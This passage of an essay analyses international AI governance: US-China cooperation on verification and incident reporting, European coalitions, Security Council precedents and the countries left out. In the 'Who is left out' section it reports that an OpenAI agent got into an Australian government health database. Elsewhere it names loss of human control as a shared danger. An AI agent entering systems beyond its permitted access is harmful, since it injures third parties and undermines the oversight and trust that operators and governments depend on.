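Verification is well suited to international cooperation because it usually confirms a claim a country has already made. If a government declares that a training run used a certain amount of computing power, a method for checking the figure does not reveal how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. They also warn that one partner could hide a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, they suggest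 developing such tools in the open and offering large rewards for finding flaws.

Protocols are easier to cooperate on because they contain what both sides already know. Evaluations are harder because a good test has to draw out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved its answers so much that some developers built the instruction into their products. Testing for cyberattack skills is especially sensitive, so a joint American and Chinese test of a model that finds software flaws would be among the hardest to arrange. A joint test for false or biased answers would be much easier.

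These results are mildly encouraging for restraint, because restraint most needs verification, and verification is one of the safer subjects for rivals to study together. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, which helped arms control. In the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic design of a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

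Rivalry therefore doesn't rule out cooperation on safety. Deeks's objection to nuclear comparisons is weaker here, because she doubts that states will build a regime for AI like the one for nuclear arms control, and sharing a safety device required no regime.

The study is a limited guide to what governments will do. It is an analysis of risks rather than an experiment, and it does not try to measure the benefits of cooperation or identify the best subjects for it. According to the study, methods for verifying computing use are at an early stage. Governments would also find it much easier to design an inspection method together than to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

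One of their suggestions could be useful straight away. They propose that countries agree on what an AI incident is, how serious it must be before anyone reports it, and who should receive which information. The US-China channel lacks these details. Both sides mostly want a definition that the other will also use, so agreeing on one looks much more like choosing a standard than like accepting restraint.

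Some of the basis for an agreement already exists. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of a Geneva security institute, argues that countries are writing similar rules without having negotiated them. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out models that took roughly 10²⁶ calculations to train, and a bill under discussion in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, in New York within about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release.

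The article identifies four dangers that officials in rival countries recognise: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems their operators cannot control. Agreement on mass persuasion may be weaker than it appears, because a government that counts foreign criticism as a threat to information security will have different messages in mind from one that does not. Agreement on the other three seems firmer. Still, shared fear is weak evidence that states will hold back, since in the restraint example both countries race even though they know it leaves them worse off.

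### Small groups and universal agreement

At the UN in September 2026, the Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China deal, and the UN's universal bodies. AI no longer lacks attention from governments. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier.

The coalition that went furthest included more than 20 mostly European countries, whose leaders called for binding safety measures without the United States or China. A group like this can agree quickly because its members already think alike and it leaves out the governments most likely to veto an agreement. Leaving them out is also its main weakness, because limits on countries with few leading developers require little sacrifice and do little to reduce the risk.

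The appeal could still have some effect. Many of its supporters belong to the EU, whose AI Act already places duties on the most capable general-purpose models sold there, wherever the developer is based. A coalition with a large market can therefore influence foreign companies without their governments' consent. That influence does not extend to models that companies keep for internal use or that intelligence agencies build for themselves. The supporting governments could also pay for the verification research that a wider agreement would need, which might do more good than a second appeal.

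The Security Council, with its binding powers and five vetoes, is at the other extreme. On 23 September France, as Council president, held a ministerial briefing on the most advanced AI, chaired by its foreign minister. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and that the subject therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

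France's argument is reasonable, and there is a precedent for acting on it. In 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The permanent members could accept this binding rule because it restricted those groups' access to the weapons but did not limit their own arsenals.

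A similar resolution on AI might require every state to stop terrorists from getting models that can help design a pathogen. The idea is not far-fetched, since Bessent said in May 2026, according to GCSP's article, that Washington and Beijing would draw up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. But the rule would conflict with the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download, including terrorists. Chinese companies depend on open release to win foreign users, and the White House wants American open models to spread as well, so the rule would restrain the permanent members' own companies.

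The bilateral channel includes the two governments whose developers matter most, so an agreement on limits between them would cover most of the world's leading laboratories at once. Two states can check each other more easily than 193 states can, and each knows whom to blame. Universal agreement becomes more important later, because a company could move its work to a country that had accepted no limits, much as shipowners register vessels where the rules are lightest. Aviation and nuclear safety both grew from narrow practical measures, as the GCSP article points out, and a universal text is likely to be better if someone has already tried its main provisions.

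#### Who is left out

Australia was the injured party when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics. But Australia is not part of the US-China channel, and nothing in the published texts would require either government to warn it. The same is true of every other country whose hospitals or power grids might be harmed by an American or Chinese accident. These countries would depend on goodwill, or on someone choosing to use the UN's directory of contact points.

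Each arrangement leaves out different countries. The European appeal includes neither of the leading AI powers. Deeks's discussions among close allies would deliberately exclude China and, as such groups usually do, most developing countries. A bilateral deal also excludes Russia, whose absence matters little for rules on building advanced models but a great deal for rules on using them in cyberattacks. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue include many more countries but cannot make decisions.

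Companies are also missing, although they would usually be the first to know about an accident. A hotline between governments is of little use if the laboratory where the accident began does not tell its own government in time.

The United States and China could reduce the problem without giving up much by publishing any definition of a serious incident they agree on. Other countries could then use it in their own laws and warnings. Those countries would again be adopting a standard they had no part in writing, which is an old complaint about standards bodies, but they might prefer that to having no warning.

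### Evidence that would separate cause from symptom

The best way to test whether these disputes prevent agreement would be to put the same proposal to the same governments in two forums. If the United States refused an incident-reporting text in the ITU and then signed it elsewhere, the dispute over the ITU would have been the obstacle. The September channel comes close to such a test, but nobody had first put that text to a UN forum. Governments also tend to choose the easiest subjects for bilateral deals, so agreement there may be due to the subject rather than the setting.

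How the two governments use the channel next should be more informative. They can now define incidents, name the officials who will answer, and run a practice call without raising the question of who governs AI. If they do so within a year or so, that would support the idea that disputes over forums have been blocking useful agreements. If they do not use the channel, disputes at the UN cannot be the reason. Secrecy and the AI race would be the more likely explanations, though hotlines can also go unused through ordinary neglect.

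American and Chinese leaders can both blame distrust for not accepting limits on AI, since nobody has a tested way to confirm what a rival is training. A serious offer of limits that included verification would reveal the most about whether distrust is the real obstacle. As verification improves, a government that fears being cheated should become more willing to accept limits, while one that simply wants to win should find new objections. Better verification tools would therefore be worth having even without a treaty, because they would show which governments were sincere in blaming distrust.

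Changes in the AI race could also help show what drives the disputes. If the cause is rivalry over capability, a government's position on forums and mandates should shift as its laboratories move ahead or fall behind. China might become less interested in a strong UN role if its companies took the lead, and the United States more interested in common limits if it lost its lead. If their positions did not change, that would suggest the disputes stem from convictions about sovereignty and regulation that both countries held long before the AI race began.
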